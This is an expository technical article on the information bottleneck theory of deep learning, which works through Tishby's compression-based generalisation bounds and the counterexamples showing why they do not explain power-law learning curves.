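# The information bottleneck as an explanation of power-law generalisation error, and the experiments that dispute it

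## Mutual information, the bottleneck trade-off and the information plane

The information bottleneck is the problem, from information theory, of finding a summary of an input that holds little information about the input but much about a label that depends on it. The computer scientist Naftali Tishby and several co-authors proposed that deep neural networks solve a version of this problem as they train, and that they do well on new data because their layers discard details of the input that are irrelevant to the label. The theory gives an upper limit on the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data. That limit shrinks as a power of the number of training examples, and the measured error of real networks also falls roughly as a power of that number. Researchers disagree about whether the limit holds, whether networks discard information in this way,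 and whether doing so makes them generalise.

Some statements of the claim are much stronger than others. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019), a review, states that each bit of compression has the same effect on error as doubling the training data. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, conclude only that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control generalisation error, but not a necessary one.

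The cause of these curves matters in practice because developers use them to plan large training runs. The exponent of the power law determines how much more data reduces error, as Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. If one mechanism produced all such curves, a developer might be able to work out the exponent for a new task before training. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) mentions that understanding the curves could also reduce the compute used to try out settings, but it finds that many data distributions produce power laws and some do not. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) discuss why error falls as a power law in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* and write, "We still do not know." Their candidate causes include the dimension of the data, power laws hidden in the structure of the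 task, and details of architecture and optimiser, but not the information bottleneck. They discuss the bottleneck elsewhere as a view of why networks generalise, and think it likely that some picture of this kind will hold.

### Entropy, mutual information and data processing

Let X be the input, such as an image, Y the label to predict, and T a representation of X. In a network, T is the values of all the units in one layer. The entropy H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible values of X, measures uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a random choice among four equally likely images has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to predict. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known.

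Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable, in bits, from knowing the other. It is the same in both directions and is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y is a copy of the result that is wrong one time in ten. The uncertainty about Y is 1 bit before seeing X and 0.47 bits afterwards, so I(X;Y) is 0.53 bits.

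Transforming either variable with a one-to-one function leaves their mutual information unchanged. For example, a reversibly scrambled image carries as much information about its label as the original does. Mutual information therefore does not measure how hard the information is to use.

By the data processing inequality, I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) if T depends only on X, perhaps with some random noise unrelated to Y. The three variables then form a Markov chain, Y – X – T, so T adds no information about Y once X is known. In the coin-toss example, suppose T is a copy of X with its own independent errors one time in ten. T and Y then disagree 18% of the time, and I(T;Y) is 0.32 bits, compared with 0.53 for I(X;Y). No later computation on T alone can recover the lost information.

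This inequality is a theorem. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses it to derive a ceiling of I(X;Y)/H(Y) on the reliability of a language model of any size or design. The ceiling is 0.53 in the coin example. Tishby's theory goes further by making claims about which information trained networks keep and which they lose, and the inequality alone is not enough to prove them.

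### Test error, the generalisation gap and learning curves

Training error is a network's error on the n examples used to train it, and test error is its error on new examples from the same source. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. *The Inductive Bottleneck* (2025), a paper on image-recognition networks, uses this definition and takes from bottleneck theory the idea that the complexity of a representation, relative to n, limits the gap.

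The gap and the test error are different quantities, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. A network with 0% training error and 8% test error has a gap of 8 percentage points. A network with 30% training error and 31% test error has a gap of only 1 point but is far less accurate. On a task with two equally common labels, a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer is wrong about half the time on both training and new data. Its gap is close to zero, and its representation holds no information about X. A limit on the gap becomes a limit on test error only after one adds the training error. The gap and the test error are easy to confuse because they are equal when a network fits its training data perfectly, as large networks often do.

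A learning curve plots test error against n. It follows a power law with exponent b when the error is proportional to n^(−b), which gives a straight line with slope −b on logarithmic axes. Halving the error takes four times as much data when b = 0.5 and about a thousand times as much when b = 0.1.

For language models, the usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the model's average surprise at the next piece of text. The power law describes only the loss above a floor that no amount of data removes. Majumdar identifies this floor with H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the output once the input is known. These laws are fitted to measurements, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the exponents need not be universal properties of the data and that the power-law form may itself be an artefact of fits that are not flexible enough.

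### From sufficient statistics to the 1999 method

In statistics, a function T of X is a sufficient statistic for Y if T keeps all the information in X about Y, that is, if I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). For example, the number of heads in a hundred tosses is sufficient for estimating a coin's bias, and the order of the tosses is irrelevant. X itself is always sufficient, so the interesting case is the minimal sufficient statistic, the coarsest one, which is a function of every other sufficient statistic.

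Compact summaries of this kind are rare. Outside the exponential family of distributions, the size of a sufficient statistic grows with the sample, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) presents the information bottleneck as a response to this rarity.

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) starts from data compression. Rate-distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression, gives the fewest bits needed to reproduce a signal to within a chosen level of distortion. Its user must first choose a measure of distortion, and that choice determines which features of the signal count. Nobody knows the right measure for recorded speech, but a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound and shows which parts of the sound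 matter to someone who wants the words. Tishby and colleagues therefore used a second variable Y, such as the transcript, in place of a chosen distortion measure.

Their method looks for the probabilities p(t|x) of representing each input x by each value t that minimise

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The number β is the most extra bits about X that the representation T may keep to gain one bit about Y. At β = 0, the best solution sends every input to a single point. As β grows without limit, the representation becomes arbitrarily detailed. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy state the same problem as finding the smallest I(X;T) that keeps I(T;Y) above some threshold. They also point out that it loosens the older notion of a minimal sufficient statistic, because T may be partly random and may lose some of the information about Y.

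In this setting, compression means a reduction in I(X;T). Other researchers use the word to mean a short description of the network's weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats the question of which notion, if either, explains generalisation as still central.

The best representation satisfies three equations at once:

1. p(t|x) = [p(t) / Z(x,β)] · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])
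2. p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x)
3. p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|t)

The first equation gives the probability of assigning input x to each value t. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D[p ‖ q] = Σ p log(p/q), with natural logarithms here. It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as q becomes a worse approximation of p. An input x is therefore assigned mostly to values t whose label predictions resemble its own, with some preference for values that are already common. A larger β makes the assignment sharper, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The second equation gives the overall frequency of each t by adding up its share of every input. The third gives the label prediction for t by averaging the predictions of the inputs it represents, weighted by how often each input occurs in t.

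Tishby and colleagues derived the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the minimisation as the right measure of distortion for this problem, rather than assuming it. Each equation needs the results of the other two, so they proposed starting from a guess and solving the three in turn, repeatedly. They proved that this procedure converges, though different guesses may lead to different solutions.

The original method takes the joint distribution of X and Y as given. A footnote in the paper sets aside the problem of estimating it from a sample, and the sample size n does not appear in the objective or the equations, so the method in this form does not predict how error changes with n.

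### Four inputs and two labels

T can discard information about the input X without losing any about the label Y. Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, where x₁ and x₂ have label A, and x₃ and x₄ have label B. If T has a different value for each input, it determines both X and Y, so I(X;T) = H(X) = 2 bits and I(T;Y) = H(Y) = 1 bit. If T instead has one value for each label, it still determines Y, so I(T;Y) stays at 1 bit. But each value of T now leaves two equally likely candidates for X, which is 1 bit of remaining uncertainty, so I(X;T) falls to 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

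| Representation T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four inputs apart | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Merges x₁ with x₂, and x₃ with x₄ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Merges x₁ with x₃, and x₂ with x₄ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Merges all four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The representation in the third row compresses the input exactly as much as the one in the second, but it is useless for prediction. The value of I(X;T) alone doesn't show whether a representation of a picture has lost the background or the subject.

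Applying the equations produces the good merger automatically. The starting point is the first row, where T has four values, t₁ to t₄, one for each input. For x₁, t₁ and t₂ predict the label equally well, with zero divergence, while t₃ and t₄ predict the wrong label with certainty, so their divergence is infinite and their share is zero. The first equation therefore assigns x₁ to t₁ or t₂ with probability one half each, and treats the other inputs likewise. After this single step, I(X;T) has dropped to 1 bit, although T still has four values and an entropy of 2 bits. The method reduces information about X, but need not reduce the number of distinct values.

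This example has no real trade-off because its labels are a fixed function of the inputs, which also causes difficulties for networks. A trade-off appears if each label is wrong one time in ten. I(X;Y) is then 0.53 bits, and the merged representation keeps all of it by holding 1 bit about X. A more compressed representation, which reports the correct group nine times in ten and the other group otherwise, holds 0.53 bits about X and 0.32 bits about Y. The first 0.53 bits about X therefore provide 0.32 bits about Y, and the remaining 0.47 bits add only 0.21.

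### Placing the layers of a network

These pairs of numbers are points on the information plane, a term that already appears in the 1999 paper. The horizontal axis is I(X;T) and the vertical axis is I(T;Y). Solving the bottleneck problem for every β traces a curve that starts at the origin, rises with a decreasing slope of 1/β, and levels off at I(X;Y). No representation can lie above this curve, and one that uses bits to encode irrelevant detail lies below it.

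Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed to describe networks by this plane, with each layer in the role of T. In an ordinary feedforward network every layer receives its input only from the layer before, so the layers form a Markov chain from X through the hidden layers to the network's prediction, Ŷ. The data processing inequality then applies at every step:

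I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Ŷ;Y).

Later layers cannot recover label information that an earlier layer has lost. If the first layer gave x₁ the same value as x₃, and x₂ the same value as x₄, no later layer could separate A from B. Information about the input cannot increase with depth either, so the points for successive layers never move right or up on the plane. Label information stays constant across the layers only if each layer is a sufficient statistic of the layer before it.

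Tishby and Zaslavsky derived two measures of quality from this picture. For a whole network they used I(Ŷ;Y). Comparing it with I(X;Y) shows how much of the available label information reaches the output. For a single layer they proposed a bottleneck objective equal to the information the layer retains about the previous layer plus β times the label information lost between the two. This objective would allow every hidden layer to be compared with the best achievable representation, whereas ordinary error measures apply only to the final output. Going up the layers would correspond to lowering β step by step.

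Tishby and Zaslavsky also suggested a reason for having separate layers. As β rises, the optimal representation changes abruptly at certain critical values, where it begins to encode a distinction it had left out. When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, for instance, the best T is a noisy linear projection of X, and Goldfeld and Polyanskiy show that its dimension jumps at each critical value. Tishby and Zaslavsky conjectured that a network's layers are best placed just past these jumps.

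All of this was a proposal, and Tishby and Zaslavsky measured no network. Their diagram of layers on the plane shows a hypothesised path. Its vertical axis is the label information lost, so the layers appear above the optimal curve; with I(T;Y) on the axis, they would lie below it. They saw no reason to believe existing training algorithms would reach the best point on the curve, though they expected successive layers to move towards it. They also used "generalization gap" to mean the label information that a network could have captured but did not, rather than the usual difference between test and training error.

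Tishby and Zaslavsky based the paper's best-known claim, "Compression is thus necessary for generalization", on a bound on how well a finite sample can estimate the two kinds of information. The claim does not follow from the geometry of the plane, which does not depend on the number of examples.

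## From compressed representations to an error bound that falls with sample size

In practice, the joint distribution of X and Y is unknown when a network is trained. Only n examples are available, so any computed value of I(X;T) or I(T;Y) is an estimate. The first bounds to include n in the bottleneck framework limit the error in these estimates. A later one, the input compression bound, limits the generalisation gap itself. The two kinds of bound differ in how much data one bit of compression can replace.

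### The error in estimated information

Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, asked how far estimated information can lie from the truth. Their procedure counts how often each pair of input and label occurs in the sample, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, and computes the two kinds of information from them. X and Y have finitely many possible values. Let K be the number of values T can take and |Y| the number of labels. If T is fixed before anyone looks at the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the estimate of I(T;Y) is at most

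(3K + 2) · log n · √(log(4/δ)) / √(2n) + [(|Y| + 1)(K + 1) − 4] / n.

The proof bounds two sources of error, random fluctuation and systematic error. Replacing one of the n examples changes the estimate by at most (3K + 2) log(n)/n. Given this limit, McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of many independent variables, bounds the random fluctuation, which gives the term with √(2n). The other term bounds the systematic error, which arises because entropies computed from sample frequencies tend to be too low.

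The number of possible inputs does not appear in this formula, and the number of labels appears only in the term that shrinks as 1/n. The limit is still loose. With ten values of T, ten labels and 95% confidence, it is 6.3 bits at n = 10,000, which is useless because ten labels have at most 3.3 bits of entropy. At n = 1,000,000 it is 0.94 bits.

A network, however, learns T from the same examples. Shamir and colleagues proved a separate theorem for that case, which holds for every possible T at once. Its main term is of order √(K|X|) · log n/√n, so the bound again depends on the number of possible inputs, |X|. Black-and-white images of 100 pixels have 2^100 possible values, whose square root is about 10^15. This bound is a worst-case simplification of a finer one, which depends on how much the probabilities p(t|x) differ from one input to another. If T ignores X, the finer bound is zero.

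From the finer theorem they also derived a bound that contains I(X;T) explicitly. The error in estimated I(T;Y) is at most √(C log(|Y|/δ)/n) times

C₁ log n · √(K · I(X;T)) + C₂ K^(3/4) · I(X;T)^(1/4) + C₃ Î(X;T),

where Î(X;T) is the estimate of I(X;T), C is a small constant, and the other constants depend on how X and Y are distributed. Compressing T from 10 bits to 9 lowers these three terms by about 5%, 3% and 10% if K stays the same. That is a modest reward for a bit of compression, and nothing in the formula is exponential in I(X;T).

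These theorems concern information, and relating them to classification error takes a further step, which Shamir and colleagues described as preliminary in their treatment. They considered sorting documents by topic, with each word replaced by its compressed value T. The probability of confusing two topics falls exponentially with the number of words in the document, and generally falls faster when I(T;Y) is higher. When topics are evenly spread, a T that keeps half of the label information needs documents about twice as long to give a similar limit on error. The exponential fall is with the length of the document being classified, not the number of training examples.

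### The 2015 form

Tishby and Zaslavsky carried these results over to deep networks. Their argument has four steps:

1. A learner has only n examples and must judge a representation by its estimated I(T;Y).
2. That estimate may be wrong by an amount of order K|Y|/√n.
3. A representation that holds I(X;T) bits about the input behaves as if it had about 2^I(X;T) values, so this number can replace K.
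4. The possible error is therefore of order 2^I(X;T) · |Y|/√n, and a representation that keeps too much of the input has no useful guarantee.

The second step simplifies the theorem for a fixed T by dropping the factor log n and moving the number of labels into the main term. Tishby and Zaslavsky also note that the bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs. This is true if T is fixed in advance, but the bound for a T chosen from the sample does depend on that number.

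The third step introduces the exponential. They justify it by saying, without proof, that a representation's complexity is its effective description length rather than the number of values it could take. The two can differ even in the small example with four inputs and two labels. There, one step of the bottleneck method left T with four values but only 1 bit about X, so K is 4 and 2^I(X;T) is 2.

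Keeping more of the input raises the label information T could hold, with diminishing returns, while the possible error doubles with every added bit. The label information a learner can be sure of therefore peaks at some intermediate level of complexity. The raw input lies beyond this peak. It holds more label information than any hidden layer, but nobody could estimate that information reliably from a feasible sample. This is the reasoning behind the claim "Compression is thus necessary for generalization". The steps support only the weaker claim that compression is necessary for this guarantee, and a network without the guarantee may still do well on new data.

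### Counting the labelings of compressed inputs

The input compression bound limits the generalisation gap directly. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, trace it from lectures that Tishby gave around 2017, through a 2019 preprint by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, Amichai Painsky and Tishby, to Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis. According to Weng's (2017) notes on one of Tishby's talks, the motivation was that classical bounds get worse as a network gains parameters, whereas in practice larger networks often generalise better. Tishby proposed counting the distinctions among inputs that the representation T preserves, regardless of the number of parameters.

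For a task with two labels, the derivation runs as follows:

1. Take one classifier, chosen without looking at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its training error and its true error differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n).
2. Take a finite class H of classifiers. The probability that at least one of them is off by ε or more is at most |H| times as large. Setting this probability equal to δ gives gap² ≤ (log|H| + log(2/δ))/(2n) for every classifier in H, including whichever one training selects.
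3. If H contains every way of labeling |X| possible inputs, then |H| = 2^|X|. The bound is then useless unless n is comparable to the number of possible inputs.
4. When X has many components and each depends directly on only a few neighbours, nearly all the probability falls on about 2^H(X) inputs, which are roughly equally likely. Information theorists call these the typical inputs.
5. Each value of T leaves about 2^H(X|T) typical inputs possible. T therefore divides the typical inputs into about 2^H(X)/2^H(X|T) = 2^I(X;T) cells.
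6. A classifier that sees only T must give every input in a cell the same label. There are 2^(2^I(X;T)) ways to label the cells, and the logarithm of this number is 2^I(X;T).

Putting that logarithm into the formula for a finite class gives

gap² ≤ (2^I(X;T) + log(1/δ)) / (2n).

In the four-input example, there are 16 ways to assign one of two labels to each input. Merging the inputs into two pairs leaves 1 bit of information and two cells, which can be labeled in only four ways.

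Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, has log(2/δ) where Weng and Galloway and colleagues have log(1/δ). The 2 comes from allowing the training error to be either too high or too low, and it makes almost no difference to the result. The proof in the thesis also mistakenly gives 2^H(X) as the number of classifiers on the typical inputs. That is the number of inputs, and the final formula requires 2^(2^H(X)), which Galloway and colleagues use. The logarithm in Hoeffding's bound is natural, so 2^I(X;T) should strictly be multiplied by 0.69. Leaving this factor out makes the limit slightly higher than necessary, but still valid.

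The derivation assumes a large number of input components and a fixed set of cells, and it counts the ways to label those cells. But training determines the cells as well as their labels. The thesis acknowledges that this "can lead to considerable overfitting" and argues that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, avoids the problem through the random motion of the weights late in training. It also notes that when I(T;Y) is low, exponentially many different representations share the same I(X;T), so the count of classifiers seems too small by a large factor. It replies that training almost never encounters most of these representations. Both replies are claims about how networks train, which the theorem does not establish.

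Goldfeld and Polyanskiy wrote in 2020 that they knew of no rigorous connection between generalisation error and the information that experimenters measure by sorting activations into intervals (binning). Kawaguchi and colleagues, who call an earlier claim of this kind an "appealing conjecture", later proved a different bound that also accounts for the simplicity of the function that computes T.

### What one bit is worth

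Suppose T holds 10 bits about the input and δ is 0.05. The input compression bound then limits the gap to 0.23 at n = 10,000 and to 0.023 at n = 1,000,000, or 23 and 2.3 percentage points for a classifier. Removing two bits at n = 10,000 halves the limit to 0.11, as does keeping all 10 bits and increasing n to 40,000.

The bound depends on the ratio of 2^I(X;T) to n, so reducing I(X;T) by one bit has the same effect as doubling the data, as *Machine learning and the physical sciences* states. In the 2015 form, which divides 2^I(X;T) by √n, a one-bit reduction halves the bound on the error, and achieving the same with data takes four times as many examples. The theorem by Shamir and colleagues that contains I(X;T) supports neither equivalence. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in representation learning, also lists a 2018 bound that depends on the square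 root of the information. The doubling rule therefore applies to one formula and is not a general law about compressed representations.

The input compression bound is uninformative once I(X;T) reaches log₂(2n), because the limit on the gap is then 1. That happens at 14.3 bits for 10,000 examples and at 20.9 bits for a million. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* states that, below this threshold, generalisation error decreases exponentially as the representation is compressed, and *To Compress or Not to Compress* repeats this. Strictly, only the upper limit must decrease exponentially, and the actual gap might already be far below it and hardly change.

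### The exponent depends on how I(X;T) grows

If I(X;T) stays fixed as n increases, the bound on the generalisation gap falls as n^(−1/2). More compression reduces only the constant in front, which lowers the line on logarithmic axes without changing its slope. The exponent of 1/2 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average over n independent examples is likely to be from its expected value. The classical bound for a finite class of classifiers has the same exponent.

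There is no strong reason to expect I(X;T) to stay fixed. Weng reports from Tishby's talk that fitting more training data requires the hidden layers to capture more information, but gives no formula for the increase. If I(X;T) grows as a·log₂ n plus a constant, then 2^I(X;T) is proportional to n^a, and the bound on the gap falls with exponent (1 − a)/2. Tishby and his co-authors did not draw this inference from the bound.

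The table shows the effect of a hundred times more data, starting from 10 bits and a limit of 0.23 at n = 10,000.

| a | I(X;T) at n = 1,000,000 | Limit on the gap at n = 1,000,000 | Exponent of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 bits | 0.023 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 bits | 0.072 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 15.3 bits | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 16.6 bits | 0.23 | 0 |

Some value of a will reproduce any exponent between 0 and 1/2, so the bound can be made to fit many learning curves after the fact, but it can't predict any of them without a theory of how I(X;T) grows with n. The exponent in the 2015 form is 1/2 − a, so at a = 0.5 the bound would not fall as n grows. The two formulas therefore give different slopes for the same measured value of a.

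The lecture version of the bound suggests one way to obtain the exponent a. In Weng's account, the cells come from an "ε-partition", which divides the inputs into small cells with similar labels. The symbol ε also denotes the gap, so the information on the right of the inequality depends on the gap it is meant to limit. If the number of cells grows as ε^(−k), as it would if one cut a k-dimensional space into cubes of side ε, solving ε² = ε^(−k)/(2n) gives an ε that falls as n^(−1/(k+2)). The exponent is then 1/4 for k = 2 and 1/10 for k = 8. This too is an inference and not a published prediction. The exponents are small, like those in the table, but the dimension k determines them, and the dimension of the data is already a candidate explanation of power laws that does not require networks to compress anything.

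### Why an upper limit is not a learning curve

A learning curve shows test error, but the bound limits only the gap between training and test error. In the four-input example, the good and bad pairings of the inputs both keep 1 bit of information about X, so the bound is the same for both at every sample size n. A classifier can reach zero error with the good pairing, but with the bad one it stays wrong half the time even as its gap shrinks towards zero.

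This objection disappears for a network that fits its training data perfectly, but the bound still gives only an upper limit on the gap. Suppose a network's gap is 0.02 at n = 10,000 and falls with exponent 0.1. If T held 10 bits throughout, the bound would start more than ten times higher and fall much faster, but it would stay above the gap until n reached about 4 million. Over that whole range the bound would be correct but would give the wrong slope. It would also be consistent with a gap that fell as 1/n.

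If the bound holds and the gap keeps falling with an exponent b smaller than 1/2 at every sample size, then I(X;T) must grow at least as fast as (1 − 2b)·log₂ n. For b = 0.1, this is about 2.7 more bits for every tenfold increase in data. An experimenter could therefore use a measured learning curve to predict how I(X;T) grows, and check the prediction wherever I(X;T) can be measured. If the gap fell this slowly but I(X;T) stayed at the same few bits as the training set grew, the network would eventually violate the bound.

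Some upper bounds do track measured curves. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) judges a bound partly by whether it captures how error depends on training-set size. It examines a PAC-Bayes bound, which weights classifiers by a prior probability instead of counting them. The networks were trained to zero training error, so the gap between training and test error equalled the test error. For 14 architectures, the exponent of the bound was close to that of the true learning curve. This was an experimental finding, which the validity of the bound did not guarantee. Galloway and colleagues, who carried out the first empirical study of the input compression bound, compared the gaps of individual models with their bounds, using at most 2,000 training examples. That comparison can show whether the bound holds, but not whether its exponent matches that of a learning curve.

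### What Tishby and his co-authors claimed about power laws

The works that introduced these bounds do not present them as the cause of measured power laws. Tishby and Zaslavsky used theirs to find the best level of complexity for a given n. In *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, the abstract of an invited talk to physicists, Tishby claimed that trained networks reach a "universal" trade-off between accuracy and the number of examples needed, meaning one that does not depend on architecture, but he did not specify a power of n.

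*Machine learning and the physical sciences* mentions a power law that relates the time needed to reach good generalisation to the number of layers. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* derives it from the random motion of the weights. If the spread of the weights grows as training time to the power α, with α at most 1/2, then sharing the compression equally among L layers shortens the time by a factor of L^(1/α), which is at least L². This law does not describe how error depends on the sample size n.

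The idea that the bottleneck explains measured learning curves is thus an extension of the theory. It is an easy one to make, since the bound has n in its denominator and real error falls as a power of n. Cagnetta and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no existing theory could quantitatively predict the exponents of any modern language model trained on natural text, and they derived theirs from the statistics of the text instead. For the bottleneck to supply such a prediction, all of the following would have to be true:

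1. The input compression bound holds when the network learns T from the same n examples.
2. The actual gap stays close to the limit, or at least falls at the same rate.
3. Training error is zero, or follows a known curve of its own.
4. I(X;T) grows with n at a rate that some theory predicts, and that rate gives the measured exponent.
5. Networks reduce I(X;T) during training, and this reduction is what makes the gap small.

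## Does low information about the input guarantee good generalisation?

The derivation of the input compression bound assumes that the number of bits in T determines how many groups of inputs a classifier has to tell apart, and that the encoder, the part of the network that computes T from X, does not depend on the training examples. Both assumptions fail in general, so a representation can hold one bit about the input while the generalisation gap stays large. Later bounds add a measure of how much the network has learned about its particular training set.

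### One bit of entropy and 2^92 inputs

Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, examined the first premise in the simplest setting, where a classifier with two labels works on X directly. The same result applies to a representation from a fixed encoder, with T in the place of X. If that encoder is deterministic, H(T) equals I(X;T). They proved that the gap is less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for any learning algorithm, if

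n ≥ (2^(6H(X)/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The counting argument behind the input compression bound gives a similar formula, but with 2^H(X) in place of 2^(6H(X)/ε). For an input with 2 bits of entropy, a gap of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the counting argument requires 350 examples, while the theorem requires about 10^38.

The proof replaces the trained classifier with a simpler one:

1. Choose a threshold α, and call an input common if its probability is at least α. There are at most 1/α common inputs because probabilities add up to one.
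2. Let the simpler classifier agree with the trained one on common inputs and give every rare input the label 0. At most 2^(1/α) such classifiers exist, so the standard bound for a finite class limits their gap.
3. The average of −log₂ p(X) is H(X). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds its average by a factor of 1/ε with probability at most ε. With α = 2^(−H(X)/ε), rare inputs therefore have a total probability of at most ε.
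4. The two classifiers differ only on rare inputs, so their true errors differ by at most ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, rare inputs are also unlikely to make up much more of the training set than they should, so the training errors are close as well.
5. The gap of the simpler classifier and the two differences in step 4 must together stay below ε, so each gets ε/3. Step 4 needs a further factor of two as a margin, which makes the exponent 6H(X)/ε.

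Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues showed that no proof can remove the 1/ε from the exponent, even by replacing Markov's inequality, which is often loose, with a tighter bound. For some distributions, no algorithm reaches error ε with fewer than 2^((H(X)−1)/ε) examples. If H(X) is 2 bits and ε is 0.01, that is 2^100 examples.

Their example has one input with probability 0.99 and M others that share the remaining 0.01 equally. Its entropy is 0.08 + 0.01·log₂ M bits. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the input is the common one, and the second is the uncertainty about which rare input it is, weighted by the 0.01 probability of getting a rare input. If the entropy is 1 bit, M is about 2^92, or 5 × 10^27. (The paper gives 2^94, but its formula yields 2^92.) The counting argument, however, assumes that an input with 1 bit of entropy has only two values that matter.

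The example contradicts the input compression bound. Suppose a coin flip has fixed the label of each rare input, and a classifier memorises its training data. A million examples include about 10,000 rare inputs, almost certainly all different, and the classifier labels them all correctly. It gets about half of all other rare inputs wrong, so its training error is zero and its test error is about 0.005. With T = X and I(X;T) = 1 bit, the bound limits the gap between these errors to 0.0016. Even though the encoder is fixed, the bound is false here for any n between about 100,000 and 10^27, a range over which the gap hardly changes while the bound falls as n^(−1/2).

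The corrected theorem does not give a power law either. Solving it for ε limits the gap to roughly 6H(X)/log₂ n. For 1 bit of entropy, the exact limit is 0.35 at a million examples and 0.17 at a trillion, so a million times more data only halves it. On logarithmic axes, the curve keeps getting flatter instead of having the fixed slope of a power law. The true rate depends on how probability is spread over the rare inputs, and this spread is also one proposed cause of measured power laws.

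The first premise does hold in one important case, when T has 2^k equally likely values. Its entropy is then k bits, and the count of cells is exact. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues also argue that a very loose bound can still help compare two problems that differ only in entropy, if it is equally loose for both.

### Why long inputs do not rescue the count

Tishby's argument used the asymptotic equipartition property to limit the number of typical inputs to about 2^H(X). This step relied on inputs having many components, such as the pixels of an image.

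The theorem describes a limit in which the number of components goes to infinity, and H(X) does too if every component contributes the same entropy. But the input compression bound is informative only when H(X) is below roughly log₂ n, which Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues put at 30 bits or less for almost all datasets in use.

An input can have many components and little entropy if each component almost always has the same value. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues consider 2^30 binary components, each equal to 1 with probability 2^(−30). The total entropy is about 31 bits (their figure of 22 is in nats). The number of components equal to 1 averages one, but it is zero 37% of the time, one 37% and two or more 26%. There are 2^30 inputs with a single 1, about 2^59 with two and about 2^87 with three. Covering 95% of the probability therefore takes about 2^86 inputs, far more than the 2^31 estimated from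 the entropy.

They also looked for a better inequality to replace Markov's when X has many independent parts. The best general one lowers the upper bound on the probability of rare inputs from ε to 1 − e^(−ε). For ε = 0.1, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.095, which barely changes the sample size.

### An encoder that memorises labels

The second premise fails more severely. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues describe an encoder that represents each training input by its label. Suppose, for example, that the task is to sort photographs into two equally common classes. If a photograph is in the training set, the encoder sets T to the photograph's label, 0 or 1. For any other photograph, it sets T to 1 if the sum of the pixel values is odd and 0 if it is even, which is unrelated to the class.

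T has two equally likely values, so I(X;T) is 1 bit. On the training data, T contains all the label information and nothing else, so no representation that keeps all of that information has a lower I(X;T). On new photographs, a classifier that uses T is wrong half the time. With n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the input compression bound limits the gap between training and test error to 1.6 percentage points, but the actual gap is 50 points.

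The bound fails because it counts the ways to label a fixed set of cells, while this encoder chose its cells after seeing the labels. In the earlier example with four inputs and two labels, fixing the cells as two pairs of inputs allows only four classifiers. But there are seven ways to divide four inputs into two cells, and a learner that can choose among them can produce all 16 possible labelings. With any number of inputs, such a learner can produce every two-label classifier, since each one is a function of some one-bit T.

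Shamir and colleagues' theorem for a learned T avoids this contradiction because its constants are so large. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out that one of these constants exceeds 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest input. The guarantee therefore becomes useful only when there is enough data for even the rarest input to appear several times, which leaves no unseen inputs to generalise to.

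Shwartz-Ziv acknowledges this difficulty in his thesis but argues that stochastic gradient descent avoids such encoders. That may well be true of real networks. But the memorising encoder and a good one can have the same I(X;T), so the explanation of generalisation would then be whatever makes gradient descent avoid the memorising one.

The objection does not apply when the encoder comes from other data. A developer might train an encoder on a large public collection of images, freeze it, and train only the last few layers on a new task. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggest avoiding the objection another way, by learning the encoder without labels. Usually, though, one training run on one labeled dataset sets every layer.

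### How often the bound held in infinitely wide networks

These counterexamples are artificial, so the bound might still hold for the networks people train. Galloway and colleagues tested this on infinitely wide networks. In these networks, the output for a given input follows a known Gaussian distribution across random initialisations, so they could calculate upper and lower limits on I(X;T), where T is the final layer's output.

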